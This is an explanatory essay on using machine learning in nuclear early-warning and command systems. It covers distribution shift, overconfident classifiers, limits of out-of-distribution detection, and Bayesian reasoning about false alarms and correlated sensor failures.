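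Major General Ty Neuman, who was in charge of planning at the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, went further and said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. In his example, software would choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces when an enemy might have compromised some of the links. A Space Force colonel on the same panel suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and analyse cyber threats.

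Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued this approach. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Correll said the Pentagon is integrating AI and autonomous systems while it replaces its nuclear forces and modernises NC3. These statements describe intentions, and officials have published little about which tools are already in use.

### Direct and indirect integration

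Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But he thought indirect integration was all but certain.

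Shanahan separates the formal nuclear command system from the many other systems that feed it, including conventional weapons, surveillance sensors, intelligence tools and data networks. Their output also shapes what leaders believe during a crisis. A program that recognises objects in drone footage, or a language model that helps an analyst draft an assessment, may influence a nuclear decision even though nobody installed it for that purpose. Shanahan's main concern is that leaders may not know AI had any part in what they are hearing.

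The warning-satellite software is hard to reconcile with his "no evidence" statement. According to Hays, the government's 2022 nuclear review lists five essential functions of NC3, the first of which is "detection, warning, and attack characterization". Before his appointment, Correll also counted missile warning as part of nuclear operations in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He added that, as the Pentagon's lead for NC3, he would oversee the integrity of the system that warns of attacks and assesses them.

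By these definitions, software that decides which tracks a warning crew sees is part of NC3. The Space Force had published its plan for such software almost two years before Shanahan's article appeared, and Neuman had already spoken about routing presidential messages. Shanahan's statement is therefore too strong as applied to the United States, unless he meant only the decision to launch, which American officials say will remain with the president. His forecast that AI would enter NC3 systems within the next decade fits the evidence better than his description of the present.

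His distinction is still useful because a system can move from one group to the other. Correll told the senators that he wanted to add "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system and use real-time data from more sources. If the data from one of those sensors were interpreted by a model built for conventional operations, the model's errors could affect nuclear warning without anyone having tested it for that use.

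### Russia, China and other nuclear states

Shanahan's "no evidence" covers every nuclear state, but Russia and China are so secretive about their warning software that we can infer almost nothing from it about what they are doing. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment to human control in 2022, but it didn't mention AI. Neither commitment would prevent a state from using a trained model to sort satellite data.

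Mishra and Reiner describe Gospel, an Israeli system that processes battlefield data and makes tactical recommendations. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so this shows that a probable nuclear state trusts AI with urgent military analysis, though not that it uses AI to control its nuclear forces.

Anything beyond this is inference. China could probably add machine learning to its simpler network more easily than the United States or Russia could to theirs. Any country with new warning satellites will also face the growth in data that drives the American programmes. Shanahan writes that nuclear and conventional systems overlap even more in some other nuclear states than in the United States, without naming those states. If he is right, AI could enter their nuclear decisions through conventional systems, perhaps without their leaders choosing it.

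### The case that AI improves warning

The argument for adopting machine learning starts with the sensors, which Stengel says produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. SciTec's executive told Breaking Defense the same about the upcoming satellites. At 6,500 events a month, one occurs about every seven minutes. An 80 per cent cut would reduce that to about one every half-hour, and the crew could examine each much more carefully.

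Machine learning could also ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Moving a simple brightness threshold reduces one but increases the other, while a model that considers dozens of features may separate missiles from glare well enough to reduce both. If it does, refusing to use it also has a downside, because crews would have to cope with the extra tracks or ignore the faintest signals.

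Agahi suggests that AI could also detect faults in the warning system itself by searching sensor readings for unusual patterns. In June 1980, for example, a program that compared the command posts' displays could have detected within seconds that they disagreed, although hand-written rules might have been enough for that.

Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles. American satellites were already doing this in the late 1970s, but some natural sources also closely matched the missile signatures. A trained model may improve this existing check.

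Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. On Blair's timetable, the president has seven minutes to decide. If software saved two minutes before the briefing ended, that would become nine. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, doubts the gain would be large, because computers already do much of the work. The benefit also depends on leaders using the extra minutes to deliberate. Shanahan thinks the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

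Sankaran proposes adding an AI adviser that could argue, during a crisis, that no attack was happening. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves a leader "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". The adviser would test the alarm from several perspectives, including some outside the technical data, and give frightened leaders reasons to hold back.

He wants the adviser to do what a few officers have done by instinct. His examples are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising readiness in 1983, when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO nuclear exercise. That Soviet alert was real, so a program that only looked for sensor errors would have found nothing wrong. To be useful in such a case, the adviser would need to suggest explanations other than an attack for the other side's behaviour.

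Sankaran's idea of an adviser that can only raise doubts is safer than most uses of AI in nuclear command, provided that leaders do not take the adviser's silence as confirmation of an attack. If it dismissed a real attack, the United States might lose its silo missiles, but the submarines at sea could still retaliate, whereas an unchallenged false alarm could lead to a nuclear war that no one intended.

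Such an adviser would be hard to train. Sankaran proposes using past false alerts, but the public record contains only a few serious ones, and their causes had little in common. For example, an adviser trained on every alarm up to the spring of 1967 would have had an example of a false alarm caused by the Moon, but none caused by a solar radio burst.

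## Why does a learned detector fail in conditions it was not trained on?

Adding the 1967 solar burst to such an adviser's training data would help it with later solar bursts, but not with a cause nobody had recorded. All software fitted to examples has this limitation. It tends to work well on data like its training set and may fail badly on other data, often while reporting high confidence.

### What training can promise

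Suppose engineers are training a classifier on infrared recordings. Let X be a recording and Y its true cause, such as a launch or a sunlit cloud. The training examples come from a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of recording and cause. Training looks for the model f with the lowest expected error under P:

expected error under P = average of L(f(X), Y) over pairs (X, Y) from P

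L is the loss, which here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In practice, engineers can only average the loss over the examples they have, and they use a smoother loss that a program can reduce in small steps.

When crews use the model, the recordings come from a second distribution, Q(X, Y). *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) defines distribution shift as a difference between P and Q. A test on recordings that engineers kept out of the training set measures the model's error under P, because those recordings come from the same collection as the training data. The result applies to real use only to the extent that Q resembles P.

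A test score does not measure how a detector performs in conditions missing from the collection of recordings. Imagine two classifiers, A and B, that give identical answers except when the Sun is very low behind the target area, where A is always right and B is always wrong. No recording in the training or test sets has the Sun there, so both score 99.9 per cent, and more testing on the same collection will never reveal the difference. If 2 per cent of the recordings in use have the Sun there, A's error rate is about 0.1 per cent and B's is about 2.1 per cent. B's extra errors would also occur within the same few hours, when a crew might mistake them for repeated confirmation.

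Having a few examples of a condition is not much better than having none. In a test set of 100,000 tracks, a model could misclassify all 20 that came from an unusual angle, and its accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

Engineers can correct for some shifts. If they know that one type of recording will be five times as common in use as in training, they can count each example of it five times. In general, they weight each example by Q(X)/P(X), where Q(X) is how common such an example is in use and P(X) is how common it is in training. If a type of recording never appears in training, P(X) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there is no example to weight. Tasche (2026) argues in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that without some assumption about how the two distributions differ, meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible.

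### Four kinds of shift

The reasonable assumption depends on what has changed. The table combines the definitions in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) with the category of unseen classes from *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). The missile examples are illustrations.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example in missile warning |
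|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | The recordings, P(X), but not what each one means | An unusual sun angle, a new type of satellite, or a damaged one with noisy pixels |
| Changed frequencies | How common each cause is, P(Y), but not how it looks | A war with hundreds of launches a day and many more fires |
| Changed meaning | What a given recording indicates, P(Y given X) | A plume from a test range that meant a test in peacetime and now means an attack |
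| New class | A cause that is not among the training labels | Burning debris from a destroyed satellite |

Inputs often change because the sensor is new. Northrop Grumman trained its false-track software on past data from satellites 22,000 miles up. The Pentagon's new low-orbit satellites will view launches from much closer and from constantly changing angles, so a model built for the old satellites may not suit the new ones. Radar has the same problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the statistics of radar images as highly sensitive to the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle.

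The labels also affect which kind of shift a model faces. A new missile is a new class for software that identifies missile types, but only a changed input for software that separates missiles from everything else. A model that labels a plume as a launch, rather than as a threat, avoids most changes of meaning, because a launch is a physical event whatever its purpose. Designers can therefore avoid some trouble by limiting the model to detecting launches and leaving people to judge intentions.

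Countries will keep developing new weapons. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, notes that hypersonic missiles can appear later on sensors or confuse the systems that detect them. Engineers can retrain a model once they have recordings of a new weapon's tests, but a country may hide some of the weapon's features until it uses them.

A war would probably bring all four kinds of shift at once. Fires and explosions would become common, debris might cross the field of view, an enemy might damage some satellites, and launches of a kind that used to be tests could now be attacks. A correction for one kind of shift usually assumes that the others are absent. For example, weighting examples by how common their cause has become works only if each cause still looks the same, which is doubtful if the sensor is damaged.

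### Training for an attack nobody has recorded

Engineers have plenty of recordings of rockets from missile tests, space launches and regional wars, but none of a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. The only nuclear attacks came from aircraft in 1945, before warning satellites existed.

Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, warns that this scarcity of data could reduce the accuracy of a trained warning system. Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, expects that such a system would have to rely largely on synthetic data. She worries it might mistake unfamiliar atmospheric phenomena for missiles, or missiles for a meteor.

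Simulation can add many of the conditions missing from the training data. Scientists understand ballistic flight well, so a program can simulate 500 missiles rising from known silo fields at any hour and in any season, and label each one exactly. It can also combine sun angles that the satellites have not yet recorded with cloud, fires and faulty pixels. Collecting the same variety from real observations might take decades.

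But a simulator contains only the effects its programmers knew about and chose to include. If the designers of the Soviet Oko satellites had trained a classifier on simulated data, they would probably have left out the same lighting conditions they failed to allow for in their actual software.

Small simplifications in a simulator can matter even when its programmers know the physics. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, a study that the French defence ministry helped fund, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise ten military vehicles in radar images. All the training images were simulated, and all the test images were real. The two simulators used the same 3D vehicle models and surface materials but calculated the radar reflections differently.

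Models trained on images from one simulator identified 80.6 per cent of the real images correctly, and models trained on images from the other identified 86.4 per cent. Combining the two raised this to 87.9 per cent, which still left about one image in eight misidentified. Camus and colleagues remark that the simulated images are hard to tell from the real ones by eye, so how realistic images look to a person is a poor guide to whether a model trained on them will work on real images. They also cite earlier research in which models trained on simulated data scored nearly 95 per cent on real images. The simulated vehicles in that research matched the real ones unusually closely, and the score fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test.

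A rocket plume is a simpler target than a tank, so missile simulations may transfer better than simulated images of tanks. But the French team could measure its remaining error because it had real images of the vehicles, and nobody has data from a real mass nuclear attack to check a simulation against. In 1979, officers found exercise data convincing enough to mistake it for a real attack, but they had never seen one either, so their mistake doesn't show that the data was realistic.

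### How a wrong answer gets a high score

A model would do less harm if its confidence score fell when it met an unfamiliar object, but the usual formula for the score does not guarantee this. For example, a classifier with the classes launch, sunlit cloud and fire might give burning satellite debris, which is none of these, raw scores of 6, 1 and 0.

| Class | Raw score | e to the power of the score | Share of the total |
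|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 6 | 403.4 | 99.1% |
| Sunlit cloud | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Fire | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

This calculation, called softmax, only compares the listed classes with one another. The result means that the debris is much more like a launch than like a cloud or a fire, judged by whatever features helped to separate those three in training, but it may still bear little resemblance to a launch. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, so if all three were 100 lower, at −94, −99 and −100, the shares would be exactly the same.

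Confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that a common type of neural network almost always gives high confidence far from its training data. Such a network divides its possible inputs into many regions, and within each region its raw scores change linearly. As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the scores usually keep growing. Wider gaps produce higher confidence, so doubling the scores in the example to 12, 2 and 0 raises the share for launch from 99.1 to 99.995 per cent.

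Pixels have a minimum and maximum value, so there is a limit to how far an image can be from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to give low confidence on distant inputs, which worked well without increasing the error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class can stop confidence from becoming arbitrarily high. Both remedies deal with data far from everything in the training set. The more worrying case for a warning crew is a harmless object that looks like a rocket, which is close to the training data.

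Sunlight reflecting off high cloud is the usual explanation for the Soviet alarm of September 1983. Suppose the Oko satellites had used the three-class model above, and engineers had trained it on recordings from the system's first nine months in service. In those recordings, sunlit cloud would be broad, moderately bright and slow to change, while launches would be small, intense and sudden. The model would learn to separate the two by those features.

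The training set covers nine months from December, so it doesn't include late September. On the 26th, the Sun, the cloud and the satellite line up in a way that is missing from the training set, and the reflection is small, intense and sudden. The raw scores are again 6, 1 and 0, and the model gives a 99.1 per cent probability of a launch. The alignment lasts for a while, so similar recordings follow with similar scores, and the crew receives several launch warnings that all look nearly certain. "Sunlit cloud" was already one of the possible answers, so an extra category for unknown objects might not have helped.

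The scores here are invented, and a real model might have done better. One that used motion as well as brightness might have rejected the reflection. Engineers could also have retrained the model afterwards with the September recordings included, which would probably have prevented a repeat. But those recordings would not have been available on the first night, either for the hand-written software or for this classifier.

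### What tests have found

The best-known military example is a target-recognition program that the US Air Force was testing. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021), Major General Daniel Simpson said the program first received data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile from an angle, then from another that searched for several from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data and said the Air Force should not give up on such software.

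The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so Simpson's anecdote cannot show which change caused the failure, though people often attribute it to the angle. Simpson is a credible official, but he did not name the program or say how many images the test used.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, isolated the viewing angle. The experiment used radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models from four downward angles, 15 degrees apart. Shaya trained networks at one or more angles and tested them at the others, always with the same amount of training data. Networks that trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate on new images from that angle. At angles missing from the training set, average accuracy was:

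- 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away
- 39 per cent at 30 degrees
- 26 per cent at 45 degrees

Random guessing would have been right 2.5 per cent of the time, so the networks had learned something that carried over. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though Shaya did not test much more data at every angle.

Changing the landscape did even more harm. Shaya trained a network on vehicles in two simple landscapes and tested it in three cluttered ones, and accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent. Much of the network's success in the familiar landscapes had come from the ground around the vehicles. When Shaya blacked out the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone, it still named the correct vehicle 75.6 per cent of the time in the familiar landscapes, but only 6.9 per cent in the new ones. When Shaya hid the background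 and left only the vehicle, accuracy in the new landscapes rose to 30.8 per cent.

Something similar could happen with missiles. If most recorded launches come from a few test ranges, a model may learn features of those places along with features of the plume. It could then give a low score to a real launch from a forest road and miss an attack.

Shaya also trained networks on all 40 vehicles at one angle but only 30 of them at a second angle, 45 degrees away. At the second angle, accuracy on the other ten vehicles was 9 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when the networks had no examples of any vehicle at that angle. The networks assigned almost 90 per cent of the images of those ten to one of the 30 vehicles they had been trained on at the second angle, apparently because they had learned to associate that angle with those 30. Adding only some of the missing examples to a training set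 can therefore reduce accuracy on the cases still missing.

Studies of infrared detection are closer to satellite warning because they involve finding tiny, faint targets against a cluttered background. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained detectors on two public datasets and tested them on a third. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports results for four of the same detectors when the training data included the test dataset. The table compares the two sets of results on the IRSTD-1K dataset. False alarms are measured in wrongly marked pixels per million.

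| Detector | Dataset in training: targets found | False alarms | Dataset not in training: targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 92.2% | 115 | 83.3% | 117 |
| DNA-Net | 95.6% | 41 | 86.7% | 106 |
| UIU-Net | 92.6% | 7,009 | 87.4% | 151 |
| SCTransNet | 94.0% | 15 | 82.3% | 86 |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different mixtures of training data and different settings. Still, all four detectors missed more targets when the dataset was unfamiliar, 13 to 18 per cent compared with 4 to 8 per cent. False alarms rose sharply for two detectors but hardly changed for ACM. UIU-Net produced by far the most false alarms when the test dataset was part of its training, which suggests that something went wrong when the researchers merged the datasets.

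Some shifts are mild. On another unfamiliar dataset, most of the detectors that Fu and colleagues tested still found 93 to 97 per cent of the targets. The researchers also tested six older methods that use hand-written rules instead of training data. A new dataset should affect these methods less, but on IRSTD-1K they found only 62 to 82 per cent of the targets, while the existing learned detectors found 79 to 88 per cent. A learned detector can lose much of its advantage in unfamiliar conditions and still do better than the rules it replaced. No government has published equivalent figures for missile warning, so it is unknown whether the same is true there.

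Public figures for systems in military use are scarce. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the US military's software for identifying objects in images and video. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then. Poor visibility also removes information from an image, so gaps in the training data may not explain the whole drop.

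### Can software recognise unfamiliar data?

If software could flag inputs unlike the classifier's training data, a crew would know when to distrust the classifier. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. One common method treats a low confidence score as a sign that the input is novel. Another takes the features that the network calculates just before its answer and measures how far they are from those of the training examples.

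In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither method measures novelty. A low score means that the model cannot easily choose between its known classes, which also happens with ordinary images that fit two of them. The features are no more reliable, because training does not push a network to learn features that its original task doesn't need. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as novel. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. Given one dog and one familiar image, the feature method picked the dog as the novel one 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

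They also tested 14 networks trained to classify a large collection of photographs. For each network, they set the novelty threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60 per cent of the novel images passed too. A detector with these error rates would wrongly flag 5 per cent of the familiar events a warning crew sees, or about 11 a day at the American rate of 6,500 events a month, and would still miss most of the novel ones. The true rates for missile data could be better or worse.

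Li and colleagues went through the usual remedies as well:

- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the examples in it resembled the novel objects that came later. A network that had cups and skyscrapers as its "else" examples could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters.
- Training the network to be unsure about a varied set of outside images improved detection on most tests, but cost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions.
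- Comparing several models and treating disagreement as a warning becomes less useful as training data grow, because the models come to agree with one another on novel inputs too.

The second result is awkward for missile warning, because engineers want a model that still recognises a launch when the sun angle is new but flags an object of an unfamiliar kind. Training it to flag unfamiliar objects can make it worse at recognising launches in new conditions.

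In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether any algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to separate them from data of an unknown kind. If familiar and novel data overlap, some recordings could be either, and no rule can sort them all correctly. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that the task is not learnable in general when there is such overlap.

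Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that learning to detect novel data can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar data. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and nobody can tell from the examples alone whether further familiar data would fill a gap or whether it belongs to something new. The two also found that an algorithm can learn to detect novel data that always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar data. But nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need unless the familiar data are also confined to a region of limited size.

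By the condition about distance, software should be able to flag random noise from a damaged satellite, because it is very unlike any normal recording. The 1983 reflection was dangerous because it resembled a launch. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases in the theory lack. But an enemy who wanted to hide an attack would have a strong reason to produce data without those properties.

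A simpler check does not use the image. Shaya notes that operators always know the angle at which a radar collected an image, so software can calculate how far that is from the nearest training angle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. A warning system could do the same with the time of year, the position of the Sun and the condition of each satellite. With such a check, Petrov's crew could have learned in 1983 that the training set had no recordings with similar lighting. The check works only for conditions that someone has thought to log, and it would not detect a new kind of object in ordinary light.

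### Do larger models and broader data solve the problem?

These failures may come from small models and narrow training sets, both of which are growing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with broader training reliably do better on novelty-detection tests, because they learn more varied features. Better training methods also help without a much larger model. Fu and colleagues found that infrared datasets differ mainly in how the fine and coarse patterns in their images line up, so they simulated such differences during training. With this and two other changes, one detector's false alarms on the IRSTD-1K dataset fell from 112 to 42 per million pixels, and the share of targets it found rose from 86.7 to 90.5 per cent.

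But the improvement has limits. To estimate the best result any method could get from a model's features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and novel images, which is not possible for a real detector. Even with the largest model they tested, which had learned from images across the internet, the classifier ranked more than 5 per cent of pairs of familiar and novel images in the wrong order on a difficult test, and the ordinary methods did worse.

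Broader data of the wrong kind may also make a detector rely more on misleading cues. Shaya repeated the vehicle tests with a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. In familiar landscapes it was as accurate as the network first trained on ordinary photographs, but it relied more on the background. In new landscapes it was right only 16.8 per cent of the time. Other researchers found it slightly better than the photograph-trained network in new landscapes, so it is unclear which is better, but neither came close to solving the problem.

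None of these studies tested the largest general-purpose models of 2026, which may cope better with changed conditions. Such a model might also improve on a three-label classifier by using knowledge from outside the sensor data, such as the Sun's position in late September.

For missile warning, though, broader data will mostly mean more peacetime data. Each year of operation adds new sun angles, weather, fires and test launches, and training on them should reduce false alarms on an ordinary day. But engineers most need recordings of a large attack, with damaged satellites and hundreds of missiles in the air, and they cannot collect those in peacetime.

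## How much should a warning be believed, and can its error rate be known in advance?

Nobody can test a warning system on a real mass attack, but officers still have to decide how much to believe its warnings. Even if the system rarely makes mistakes, almost every warning will be false if attacks are much rarer than mistakes.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

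odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if there is an attack than if there is none. The odds of an attack before the warning come from the base rate, which is how often attacks happen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system reports every attack and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 half-hours without an attack. Its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000. If the odds of an attack in any half-hour of a quiet year are one to a million, or about one attack every 57 years, a warning raises them to one to 1,000, so the chance that the attack is real is about 0.1 per cent. If a crisis has already raised the odds to one to 1,000, or about one attack every three weeks, the same warning raises them to one to one, which is a 50 per cent chance.

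Cold War records suggest that 1,000 is a reasonable likelihood ratio. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that from 1977 to 1983 NORAD officers held 999 conferences about possible threats to North America and six threat assessment conferences. Those seven years contain 122,640 half-hours. If a real attack would certainly have led to both kinds of conference, the likelihood ratio was about 120 for the first kind and 20,000 for the second.

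Evidence against an attack works in the same way. If radars would detect 99 per cent of real attacks by a certain minute and have detected nothing by then, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100, which turns a 50 per cent chance into 1 per cent. Before that minute, the lack of a detection is almost no evidence against an attack.

The weak point is the base rate, which nobody can measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats these probabilities as degrees of belief and notes that they may be fuzzy because so little evidence supports them. Two advisers could therefore agree completely about the sensors and still give the president opposite advice. If one puts the odds before the warning at one to 1,000 and the other at one to 100,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should raise the first adviser's estimate to 50 per cent and the second's to 1 per cent.

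NORAD took the base rate into account, but crudely. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's description of a procedure that in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment, so a serious crisis and one false alarm could be enough to produce one. Bayes' rule supports taking a warning more seriously in a crisis, but not treating tension as if it were a radar detection. A president who heard "high confidence" might also assume that two sensors agreed, and then count the crisis a second time.

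### When the likelihood ratio changes

A crisis can also change the likelihood ratio. Suppose fires, debris or a damaged satellite make false alarms 100 times as common, so that they occur in one half-hour in ten. The true ratio falls to 10, but the display still implies 1,000 because engineers measured the system's performance in peacetime. The table shows the chance of an attack after a warning in each case.

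| Odds before the warning | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 | Likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 1% |

In the crisis, leaders see a 50 per cent chance of an attack when the right figure is about 1 per cent. There would be about five false alarms a day, so the crew would know after a day or two that something had changed, but not at the first alarm.

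A classifier's confidence score can mislead even when each kind of track looks as it did in training, because the score also depends on the proportion of real launches in the training set. Suppose that half the training tracks were real launches and the model gives a new track a score of 99 per cent, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 99. If crews see 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the odds that this track is a missile are 99 to 1,200, a probability of about 7.6 per cent. Engineers therefore need to check calibration, the match between confidence scores and how often the answers are right, on the tracks that crews actually receive. They can correct the score if they know the new proportion of real launches, but nobody knows what it would be in a nuclear war.

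### What fewer false tracks would mean

For the American warning satellites, Reim gives a figure of 1,200 false tracks for each real missile, so about one track in 1,201 is a missile. If the Space Force's filter removes 80 per cent of the false tracks and discards no real launches, 240 false tracks will remain for each missile, and one track in 241 will be real. With the 70 per cent reduction that Northrop Grumman gives, 360 would remain, and one track in 361 would be real.

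The filter passes every real track and one false track in five, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 5. If it removed 70 per cent of false tracks instead of 80, the ratio would be 3.3. Either ratio is useful to a crew with thousands of tracks to examine, but adds little towards the certainty that a nuclear decision would require. The ratio is also a poor guide to missed launches, since a filter that discarded one real missile in 20 would still have a ratio of 4.75.

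The improvement may be even smaller by the time a warning reaches a commander. If the software removes only the obvious false tracks, the crew would have rejected most of them anyway. The difficult ones would still get through, so the number of serious false alarms might hardly change. To find out, the Space Force would need to count how many false tracks get past the crew with and without the filter. The published figures do not include that count.

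Even a perfect filter would only identify real launches, most of which are tests, space launches or attacks in regional wars. The satellite figures imply about five real launches a month. If a nuclear attack came once every 57 years, as in the invented example, crews would see more than 3,000 harmless or distant launches for each attack on their own country. They need other evidence, such as the missile's direction and the number of launches, to tell such an attack from the rest.

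### Two checks with a shared fault

A second sensor can provide much stronger evidence if it is independent of the first. Suppose infrared satellites and radars each have a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in a given half-hour. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both give a false alarm in that half-hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of the faults affect both sensors. These common-cause failures have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, and each produces two false alarms at once. The remaining faults coincide with a chance of only 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The total chance of a double false alarm is therefore about 1 in 10,000, which makes it 100 times as likely as with independent sensors. Reducing the proportion of shared faults from a tenth to a hundredth would help about as much as making both sensors ten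 times more reliable.

Marsh's thesis shows how much can depend on this assumption. It compares launching on evidence from one type of sensor with waiting for evidence from both types. Marsh took the rate of serious false alarms as one a year, so under the first policy a president might face a false alarm that could lead to war about that often. Under the second, false alarms on the two types of sensor would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. Land-based missiles have a flight time of 30 minutes, so the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance is 27/525,600, and such a coincidence would happen on average once every 19,467 years.

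Marsh concluded that under this policy the United States would "probably never accidentally launch a retaliatory strike". But the calculation assumes that the two types of sensor fail independently. If one false alarm in ten affected both, the wait would be ten years. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 study by Carter, who thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false information at the same time, but warned that the system might defeat itself if they shared a way of failing.

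A faulty chip affected several command posts in 1980. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), on 28 May it caused displays of 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command and 9,000 at the reserve command post in Maryland. The same fault produced both displays, though they seemed to confirm an attack. The different totals gave officers a reason to doubt the warning, which would have been more convincing if every post had received the same wrong number.

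Machine learning can cause two sensors that share no hardware to give the same false warning. Suppose one team trains a model for infrared data and another trains a model for radar, and both use the same simulator to produce examples of an attack. The simulator leaves out the debris from a satellite that breaks up and burns. This debris is hot enough for infrared satellites to detect and solid enough to reflect radar, and neither model has learned to reject it, so both report missiles. The sensors work on different physical principles, as the two-sensor rule requires, but the models' training data have the same gap.

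Two models can also make the same errors if the same analysts labelled their training data or if engineers adapted both from one earlier model. Using models from different companies would help only if the companies had different data. Models trained on more data also tend to agree more on novel inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The link is closest when one model combines data from both sensors into a single verdict. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese research on this approach, including a study by people associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang. Combining data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and lets the system keep working if a sensor fails. But a combined verdict can make it hard to tell which sensor detected what, and an officer with only minutes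 to act may rely on it instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

Such a model could also be overconfident. If it treated the two sensors in the example as independent, it would calculate a likelihood ratio of a million when the true ratio was about 10,000. In a quiet year, when the odds of an attack before the warning were one to a million, it would report a 50 per cent chance of an attack when the right figure was 1 per cent.

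Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm two-sensor rule. They base this mainly on published research and military writing, where they find much enthusiasm for combining data but little discussion of political safeguards. They admit that it is hard to be confident, and a secret rule might not appear in a technical journal. They suggest that software that assesses each type of sensor separately would be one sign of a safer design.

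### How long a clean record must be

All these calculations need a false-alarm rate, but the most serious false alarms are too rare for anyone to measure their rate quickly. If they occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of having none in n years is e to the power of −rn, which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n years without one, we can therefore conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n a year, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

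It takes 30 years without a false alarm to show that a system produces them less than once a decade, and 300 years to show that it produces them less than once a century. A single false alarm during a trial of n years raises the upper limit on the yearly rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below once a decade would then take 47 years.

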